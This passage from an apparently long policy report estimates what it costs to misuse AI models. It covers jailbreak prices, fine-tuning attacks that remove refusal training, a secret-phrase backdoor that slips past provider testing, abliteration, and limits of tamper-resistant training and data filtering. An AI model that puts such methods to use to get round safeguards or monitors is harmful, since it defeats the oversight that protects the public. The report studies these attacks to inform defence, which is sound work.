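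GLM-5.3 then closed most of the gap Kimi K3 had left in exploit building, nearly matching Claude Mythos Preview on the same kind of Chrome test. On a harder internal test at Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. On both tests, the difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about four months before GLM-5.3 came out, a lag that fits AISI's range.

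A developer can also widen the gap on purpose. Moonshot removed data related to hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. The filtering seems to have slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability without stopping it, since K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

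### Switching to a cheaper model

If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try another. The attacker's cost for a task is therefore the lowest total cost among the models capable of doing it.

If Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 could all do a task, and only the cost of building one attack mattered, an attacker would choose Grok and pay $58, FAR.AI's average for that model. The attacker would pay the same if Anthropic made Claude ten times as hard to jailbreak. If SpaceXAI made Grok as hard to jailbreak as Claude, the attacker would switch to Gemini and pay $278. If Google then did the same with Gemini, the attacker would pay $1,200 to alter GLM-5.3, and further improvements to hosted models' safeguards would no longer raise the price.

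The high price of a strong hosted model therefore protects only what cheaper models cannot yet do.

| What the task needs | Cheapest capable model | Effect of a strong hosted model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit work that GLM-5.2 can do | An unaltered open-weight model | None on the price |
| The ability of GLM-5.3, for openly malicious requests | A weak hosted model or an altered GLM-5.3 | None on the price |
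| Ability that only the best-defended hosted models have | A strong hosted model | The attacker has to pay to defeat them |

In biology, however, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for any of the four hosted models. An attacker who gives up on them would probably turn to an open-weight model. The Next Web reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on SaferAI's biology tasks, and that it refused none of the tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Strong biology safeguards on all four hosted models may therefore deny attackers only a few months of AI progress, although SaferAI's tasks do not show whether a novice could use the answers to build a weapon.

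Switching models takes work, which is the main reason to doubt such a simple calculation. The attacker has to learn which models are capable enough, adapt the work to a new one and check its answers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race between three outcomes: the attacker gives up, attracts the attention of security staff or finds a weak model. A well-defended provider that catches people on their first attempt can stop some of them before they switch, and the price formula leaves out this benefit.

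An attacker who doesn't need the ability now can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. If they match today's best hosted models in four to seven months, waiting would save the attacker the $85,200 or more that six months of attacks on a strong hosted model would cost.

Strong safeguards on a hosted model are worth more if defenders use the months before a comparable open-weight model arrives to fix vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers cannot use the later open-weight model to exploit flaws that have already been fixed, at least on computers whose owners install the updates.

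### Whom would each price deter?

An attacker who wants money should stop when the total cost exceeds the expected proceeds. A fraud with a one-in-five chance of bringing in $20,000 has expected proceeds of $4,000. That would pay for a weak hosted model or for removing GLM-5.3's refusals, but not for a single jailbreak at $14,200. Attackers with political or personal motives don't weigh proceeds this way and are limited instead by the money and skill they can get.

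Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers a given price turns away, so the table below is a matter of judgement.

| Cost of building the attack | Where an attacker finds it | Might deter | Unlikely to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Unaltered open-weight models that do not refuse; free altered copies | People who do not know that these models exist | Anyone who looks for them |
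| $58 to $600 | Weak hosted models, for an attacker who has a toolkit | Impulsive users and people without technical skill | A skilled individual with a credit card |
| $1,200 to $4,400 | Removing the refusals from a very large open-weight model | Most individuals, because of the skill and hardware involved | A criminal group with a competent engineer |
| $14,200 or more, for each replacement | The best-defended hosted models | Individuals and small groups | States and large criminal organisations |

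Some attackers are willing to pay what jailbreaks cost today. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking. They also report that researchers have found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that resisted all of FAR.AI's attacks, to help with cyberattacks. Nobody has published what that jailbreak cost to find.

For the weaker attackers, skill is probably a bigger obstacle than money, unless somebody else has already published a toolkit or an altered model.

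### Rating a jailbreak by more than its price

A jailbreak can be cheap without being dangerous. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 (no practical concern) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic published the draft when it brought back Claude Fable 5, which it had suspended after the US government restricted access to the model over an alleged jailbreak.

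The draft scores the same four qualities as the Frontier Model Forum's scale: capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. Unreliable answers lower the score for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Ease of use depends on how much skill the attacker needs with language models, not with hacking. For ease of discovery, a public jailbreak gets the highest score, and one that took months of specialist work gets zero.

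A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores, so even a free, universal jailbreak would not count as serious if it gave attackers no added capability.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. At that time, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have scored high on capability gain, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

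The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, but the company may assign a higher one. It might do so if a jailbreak exposes an unknown flaw in important software, if the weakness will take a long time to fix, or if an attacker could combine it with other jailbreaks. These exceptions cover cases where a narrow or unreliable attack does great damage once.

The scale accounts for substitution through its capability-gain score. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. As open-weight models improve, they will match more of what a jailbroken hosted model can do, and the same jailbreak's rating will fall. That fall would mean attackers have a cheaper alternative, so a government that tracked only the ratings could mistake a growing threat for better safeguards.

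## What does an attack cost when hosted access and fine-tuning are combined?

Hosted and open-weight models differ in where they run and in who can change the weights. Either difference could explain why the best-defended hosted models cost so much more to misuse. Fine-tuning services help separate the two explanations because they let a customer change a model's weights while the provider keeps them. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the API.

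### The first attacks, 2023

OpenAI launched its fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. Two months later, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that they had trained the model on ten harmful requests with answers. They then sent it 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the responses. The share of responses given the worst score for harmfulness rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after.

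The same fine-tuning also worked on an open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to about 80% with 50. The models differ in size and training, so these results do not show that hosted models are easier to attack. But keeping GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights on OpenAI's servers did not protect its refusal training from fine-tuning.

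In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 harmful examples. The model then answered 56 of 59 test requests (94.9%), compared with 4 before fine-tuning. The model's scores on five standard tests of ability fell by no more than three percentage points.

Both papers give a cost, and both figures are fairly reliable. Zhan and colleagues put the total at under $245, with $180 for the training examples and $63.18 for the training. OpenAI did not yet sell fine-tuning for GPT-4, so the researchers assumed it would cost 30 times as much as for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They give the GPT-3.5 price as $0.080 per thousand tokens, but their totals are only correct if the price is $0.008 and the training makes three passes over the examples.

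Qi and colleagues give $0.20 as the upper limit on their cost, which buys 25,000 tokens of training at $0.008 per 1,000 tokens. They made five passes over ten examples, so each example could have been up to 500 tokens long, which is plenty for a short exchange.

The $245 figure is probably too high for an attacker. It includes $135 in wages for writing harmful requests, but only $17 of that is for the hour or so that students spent writing. The rest is what it would have cost to write the requests that the team took from an earlier study. Without it, the total is about $125.

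### Attacks on screened services, 2025

OpenAI was already screening training data in 2023, but its filter did not stop the ten-example attack. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began to block some harmful prompts, but the researchers' own examples still got through.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could then fine-tune. These included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, and Claude 3 Haiku, which Amazon offered through its Bedrock service. OpenAI and Bedrock screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI service did not.

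Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply with requests that use a particular kind of jailbreak. The training data contained 100 harmful examples mixed with many more harmless ones. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. Attacking GPT-4.1 took less than an hour in total, including ten minutes of an engineer's time. The most effective version came close to the maximum harmfulness score on nearly every model, and some newer models seemed more vulnerable than older ones.

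Screening weakened the attack, because an attacker who has to hide harmful examples among harmless ones gets a less compliant model or needs a better method. Vertex AI had no filter, so the team could also train Gemini on harmful examples alone. This raised the harmfulness score by about 50 points out of 100 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and by 10 to 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

*Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) describes a cheaper way to get harmful training data past a provider's checks. Each run on OpenAI's service cost about $6 and took five to ten minutes. The researchers report that OpenAI rejects a whole job if it flags a single example, and that it blocked their early attempts. The $6 is for one run of the finished attack and excludes the failed attempts and the researchers' time.

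| Source | Hosted models | Harmful or specially written examples | Cost | Result after training | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | Under $0.20 for training | 88.8% | The worst harmfulness score on one response |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245, including the examples | 94.9% | A full or partial answer |
| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 100, among many harmless ones | About $50 per job | Score of 0.8 or more out of 1 with the strongest attacks | Not a success rate; measures willingness and detail |
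| Li and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions | About 500 | About $6 per run | 96–99% | The worst harmfulness score on any of five responses |

The apparently best result, in the last row, comes from a test that is easier to pass. If each response has an independent 50% chance of being harmful, five tries produce at least one harmful response about 97% of the time. The fine-tuned models may therefore have complied only about half the time on a single try. Needing several tries hardly matters to an attacker who pays a fraction of a cent per question.

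The researchers in these studies did not check whether the harmful answers would work in practice. Murphy and colleagues note that their measure covers whether an answer is direct and specific, but not whether it is correct. Three of the four OpenAI models they tested for general knowledge did about as well after the attack as before, so the training probably didn't damage the models' abilities much.

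### What the provider still controls

Because the provider runs the training, it can add safety examples to the training data as well as filter it. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful responses fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still above the original model's 1.8%.

The provider can also test the finished model before the customer uses it. This catches careless attackers and customers who damage the safeguards by accident. For example, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public dataset with no harmful purpose raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. A careful attacker can evade the test by training the model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. One such model gave harmful responses to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary test and 63.3% when the phrase was present.

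A classifier that screens the fine-tuned model's answers would be harder to get around, because fine-tuning the model does not change the classifier. None of the four studies reports that such a classifier blocked the model's answers. The attacker could train the model to disguise its answers, but Murphy and colleagues found that disguised answers tended to be lower in quality.

The provider can also require proof of identity, ban the account and delete the fine-tuned model. The researchers did not have to hide who they were, and Zhan and colleagues worked with OpenAI, so their reported costs don't include false identities or replacement accounts.

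### Which services remain in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. In July, the company also shut out customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop new training for everyone else on 6 January 2027.

OpenAI will also shut down the altered models. Its *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two models that researchers attacked in 2023. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. The page gives no reason for ending the service, so the decision may have nothing to do with these attacks.

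OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind the company's best models. In May 2026, a customer wrote in the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were available for fine-tuning. An attacker who paid $6 for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 got a model released in April 2025. By the summer of 2026, open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 were far more useful for cyberattacks than GPT-4.1.

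Business customers can still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, according to Tessl, a software company that wrote about OpenAI's decision. Google and Amazon may have changed their screening since the 2025 tests.

Other companies fine-tune open-weight models for customers without their own hardware. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers this for Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, and promises that customers will own the result. The cloud company Crusoe launched a similar service in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) reports that customers upload their data, start the job in a few clicks and can download the finished weights. An attacker using such a service doesn't have to rent or manage GPUs, but the company can still inspect the data and vet the customer first.

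| Arrangement | Can the user change the weights? | Who holds the changed copy? | What the provider can do after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | No | There is none | Fix the jailbreak, ban the account |
| Fine-tuning service for a hosted model | Yes, through training data | The provider | Delete the copy, ban the account, close the service |
| Fine-tuning service that returns the weights | Yes, through training data | The user | Ban the account |
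| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes, directly | The user | Nothing |

### Training an open-weight model on a hosted model's answers

An attacker can also use a hosted model to improve an open-weight one. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked hosted models harmless questions and used the answers to train open-weight models whose refusals other people had already removed.

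The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, tested the results on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap between the open-weight model and a hosted model without safeguards the training had closed:

gap recovered = (trained model − original model) ÷ (hosted model − original model).

If the original model scores 1, the hosted model 3 and the trained model 2, training has recovered 50% of the gap. Training recovered 38.8% of the gap between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 24.7% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training on chemistry textbooks or on an open-weight model's own answers helped little or made the results worse, so most of the gain came from the hosted model.

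Better hosted models produced better training material. The same Llama model closed 71.1% of the original gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when trained on answers from Claude 4 Opus. An attacker can therefore benefit from a new hosted model without getting it to answer a harmful question.

Classifiers made it harder to collect answers for training. A version of Claude guarded by Anthropic's classifiers refused 99.92% of the first set of questions, and refused to name the easiest and safest chemical to make. The researchers then wrote different questions and collected 4,035 usable answers. Training on these recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% from training on answers from a model without the classifiers.

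Refusing harmful requests still has some value even when an attacker can train another model. Training on harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, while training on comparable harmless answers recovered 33.7%, about a third less.

Kaunismaa and colleagues report using 9.7 million tokens of training material but don't give a dollar cost. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $146. The training probably adds little, since Volkov fine-tuned a model of the same size for under $2.50 in 2024. Choosing questions and checking that the training helped would likely be the larger expense.

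The percentages come from a language model that compared sets of instructions, and nobody tested the instructions in a laboratory. The model agreed with human experts on 88% of the pairs they judged, but it missed about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. In chemistry, one such mistake can ruin a procedure, so recovering 40% of the gap does not mean that an attacker is 40% of the way to a weapon.

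These models are also old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and an attacker in late 2026 could download a much stronger open-weight model than Llama 3.3. A stronger model might gain less from the same training because it already knows more of the material. Screening individual answers is not enough, since each one looks harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could check customers' identities and give only vetted users access to advanced scientific abilities.

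### Does the price depend on the weights or on the server?

The cost of defeating refusal training depends mostly on who can change the weights. Murphy and colleagues also tried several strong jailbreaks on models that they had not fine-tuned. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 for harmfulness and the other models below 0.5, while the best fine-tuning attacks reached 0.8 or more. The models ran on the same companies' servers in both cases, so the difference came from being able to train them.

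*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Qi and co-authors, concludes that removing safeguards is as easy and affordable for hosted models as for open-weight ones. That was a fair conclusion at 2023 prices, as long as the provider offered fine-tuning. The brief also says that fine-tuning services bring the risks of hosted and open-weight models closer together, which is easier to defend than saying the risks are equal.

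Control of the server matters more after an attack has worked, because the provider can delete the altered model. If the provider did so every month, six months of access would take six fine-tuning jobs at $50 each, or $300 in total. Anthropic estimated that removing GLM-5.3's refusals once would cost $1,200. Repeated deletion would therefore not make the hosted route more expensive over that period unless new accounts were costly or the provider learned to block the attack.

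Closing the service has a much larger effect. A newcomer can no longer buy a fine-tuning job from OpenAI and would have to get into an existing customer's account. Meta cannot cut off access to the copies of Llama 2 that people have already downloaded.

Because a provider controls the server, it can also keep classifiers running around a model after fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. These classifiers may account for much of the high cost of attacking the best-defended models, but nobody appears to have measured their contribution by fine-tuning a model that has strong classifiers and pricing the attack.

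## How far can tamper-resistant training raise the price for open weights?

Developers can't run classifiers around downloaded copies of a model, so anything that makes those copies harder to misuse has to be in the weights before release. Developers can train the model so that its refusals are hard to remove, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it so that an attacker who removes the refusals gains little.

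Hard-to-remove refusals are meant to make the attacker use more computing and trial and error, because ordinary fine-tuning no longer works quickly. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge is meant to require even more work, because the attacker has to find suitable text, judge whether it is right, and train the model on it for longer.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Ordinary refusal training makes the released model safe. TAR tries to make the model safe after somebody has fine-tuned it for harm. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard and repeats four steps:

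1. Fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights in the direction that would have left the attacked copy less harmful.
4. Adjust them also to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, training looks for the θ that minimises

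a × harm(attack(θ)) + b × lost ability(θ),

averaged over many simulated attacks. The developer chooses a and b to set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The success of tamper-resistant training depends heavily on how it measures harm. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's training error, the attacker struggled for the first few steps but soon recovered. Rewarding the model for staying uncertain about dangerous text worked better, holding the simulated attacker back for the whole attack.

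TAR worked much better for hiding knowledge than for protecting refusals. Without any defence, Llama 3 8B answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Under the same attacks, models with older defences went back up to between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's score on questions from other subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

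TAR strengthened refusals only slightly. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs an average of 1.6 attempts per success instead of 1.4.

Later tests were less favourable, even for knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other teams, one led by Xiangyu Qi, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning not used during training, and an attacker who has the weights could switch to one of those.

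### Attacks that need no training

A defence against fine-tuning may do little against other attacks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against abliteration and prefilling in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

SEAM is meant to make a model worse at everything if an attacker fine-tunes it on harmful examples. Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors on the training examples. SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the one that improves ordinary answers.

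The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after abliteration, on three public sets of requests.

| Requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a rise from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a smaller, one-billion-parameter TAR model. The TAR model already answered 29% of the HarmBench requests before the attack, so the starting point was not always below 10%. The range describes abliteration, while prefilling alone usually added only a few percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter models.

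TAR looks much stronger than SEAM here, but its results vary widely. Kuo and colleagues report 33% for abliteration of the TAR model on HarmBench in one place and 77% in another, for what should be the same test. In a separate experiment with the same base model, abliteration succeeded on 83% of the BeaverTails requests with TAR, compared with 26% in the table. How much TAR helps may depend heavily on how the developer does the training.

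All the rates in the table count a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it. An attacker with a private machine can make and try all of them, but someone who wants to publish an altered file needs a single version that answers most requests. Kuo and colleagues picked one version in advance by testing it on other requests. The version they picked answered 58%, 84% and 8% of the three sets for SEAM, and 6%, 30% and 40% for TAR. Ten versions picked this way recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. Kuo and colleagues give no price, but for a model this small the work probably costs a few dollars of GPU time.

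The defences reduced the model's ability, including for honest users, by more than abliteration did. On a test of general knowledge, the undefended model scored 68.0%, the SEAM model 63.0% and the TAR model 47.4%. Abliteration changed each of these scores by no more than 1.5 points.

Kuo and colleagues propose *abliteration-resistant tuning* (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack, abliteration. During training, the developer abliterates the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the abliterated version is worse at producing harmful text. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate of abliteration to 67% and that of fine-tuning to 43%, from 76.6% on the undefended model. On a smaller Gemma model, ART alone raised the share of harmless requests refused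 from zero to 11%.

An attacker whose success rate falls from 99% to 65% of requests pays about one and a half times as much per answer, but the original price was close to zero. Retrying may not help with the remaining 35%, since dozens of altered versions of each request have already failed. An attacker who needs one of those answers would have to try another kind of attack, such as fine-tuning.

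### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a model remains exploitable as long as it contains the harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats.

Their filter checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The stricter version discards the rest. In the milder version, a small language model checks the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restores the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But it can't be applied to a finished model, so a developer has to plan for it before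 the most expensive part of the work begins.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, but did about as well on everything else. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a defence that disrupts an already trained model's internal processing of dangerous material.

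O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. They describe the models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps (300 million tokens), more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. This was the longest attack they ran, so they didn't establish how much fine-tuning it would take to defeat the defence.

Researchers who cite the result disagree about what it means. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 steps as the training needed to recover the lost performance. On that reading, 10,000 steps is enough to defeat the filter. If the models had still not recovered that performance by the end of the run, the figure is a minimum. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this much training "is not a very large amount" in absolute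 terms.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a fact that the attacker supplies in a document. The filtered models did well on questions that came with the relevant passage, which a search tool might also supply. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

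Filtering also seems to work only for facts, not attitudes. Models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to fine-tune into producing it, probably because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Teaching a model false facts about biological threats did not help, and often raised its score on questions about those threats.

A filter at a commercial developer may remove less than the one in Deep Ignorance did. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering at Anthropic reduced a model's above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%. If guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model 55% (invented numbers), the filtered model would score about 45% and keep most of the capability the test measures.

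### From training steps to dollars

Papers on tamper resistance usually measure an attack in training steps, which say little about what the attacker pays. A common rule converts them into computing:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations to make a prediction, and in about four more to work out how to change the weights. Deep Ignorance's longest attack therefore takes about

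6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.24 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A modern data-centre GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 31,000 seconds, or 8.6 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $17.

The table applies the same assumptions to other cases. It uses 30,000 tokens per step in every case, although step sizes differ between studies. For a model of GLM-5.3's size, the rule counts only the 40 billion active parameters.

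| Training | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps on 8 billion parameters, the usual length of the attacks on TAR | 0.5 | $1 |
| 10,000 steps on 6.9 billion parameters, as in Deep Ignorance | 8.6 | $17 |
| The same text on a model of GLM-5.3's size | 50 | $100 |
| Ten times as much text on a model of GLM-5.3's size | 500 | $1,000 |

Even if TAR had resisted every 500-step attack, it would have guaranteed only that a successful attack cost more than about a dollar. The estimates in the last two rows are rougher than the others. Very large models have to be spread over many GPUs, which wastes some computing power, and nobody has measured how much text it would take to restore filtered knowledge to a model of that size.

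These prices cover one successful run that trains all the weights, and leave out failed runs, testing, storage and wages. The estimate for Deep Ignorance agrees with the time the attack took. O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two GPUs for attacks that included four training runs. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four and put a single full run at about ten GPU-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. If each run took 17 hours, it would use 34 GPU-hours and cost $170. Almost anyone who could carry out the attack could afford any of these sums.

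### Why data and expertise may cost more

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting the training text. They had a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents on biological threats from WMDP, a public test. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions, which also cover chemistry and computer security. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000, the text would cost more than a thousand times as much as the GPU time.

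A real attacker might pay more, because WMDP deliberately excludes dangerous information. Somebody has to know which documents matter, obtain them and notice the errors. Two weeks of a specialist's time at an assumed $100 an hour comes to $8,000, over 400 times the cost of the computing. The attacker also needs a way to check the retrained model's answers. The biology test used in these studies can't do that, because it consists of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

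The price may also be lower, because the attacker may need only a small part of the missing knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues got useful training material from a hosted model's harmless answers for perhaps $146. If somebody publishes the retrained model, later users also avoid the cost of the data. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

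### Where the missing data is public

Much of the biological data that a developer might withhold from a model is free to download. *Protein language models* learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the models' weights. Wei, Siegel and Henderson note in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers of open-weight models such as Evo 2 rely on data filtering to prevent misuse.

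Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, tested this by training versions of ESM-2, an existing protein model, with and without proteins from viruses, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins.

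The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, until the models performed as well as unfiltered ones of the same size. The table shows the cost of the slowest recovery they report, at $4 per GPU-hour. The two smaller prices come from applying the study's conversion rate to its operation counts.

| Parameters | Operations (× 10¹⁸) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | About $1 to $1.50 |
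| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47 to $79 |

In its October 2026 summary of the study, AISI called filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The prices leave out the cost of finding data, which Maiwald and colleagues consider reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. An attacker without the withheld data could also recover some of the model's ability to predict viral mutations. Fine-tuning on non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the original gap on one set of tests and 33% on another.

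The researchers suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The largest model they tested had almost five times as many parameters as the next largest and cost three to six times as much to restore. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion parameters would cost $4,700 to $7,900 to restore, about as much as the higher estimates for removing the refusals from GLM-5.3. This projection extends the trend far beyond the few small models tested, each of which the team trained only once.

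The study measures how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has established how such scores relate to the danger of misuse. Most of the loss from filtering came from one family of viruses. For some other families, filtering barely changed the predictions about mutations, so there was little to recover. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data an attacker would need to retrain them.

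### What it takes to add ability

An attacker may want to go beyond restoring the knowledge that a filter removed, and make a model better at dangerous work than it would have been without the filter. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how far this could go by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

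Removing the refusals was the easy part. The team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests, which brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general ability.

Adding ability in biology took much more work. The team trained the model to use a web browser and assembled public biology tests, private datasets (some made with outside specialists), and the browsing data used for one of OpenAI's products. They also made a new dataset of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for the model to find, because it lagged furthest behind human experts at that task. Wallace and colleagues note that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build some of these datasets.

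OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong engineering skills and a seven-figure computing budget, which is not a figure for OpenAI's own spending. At $2 per GPU-hour, the minimum such budget, $1 million, buys 500,000 GPU-hours, 227 times as many as Anthropic used to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3.

The gains were modest. The trained model beat OpenAI's hosted model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Letting many copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability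 in either field. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

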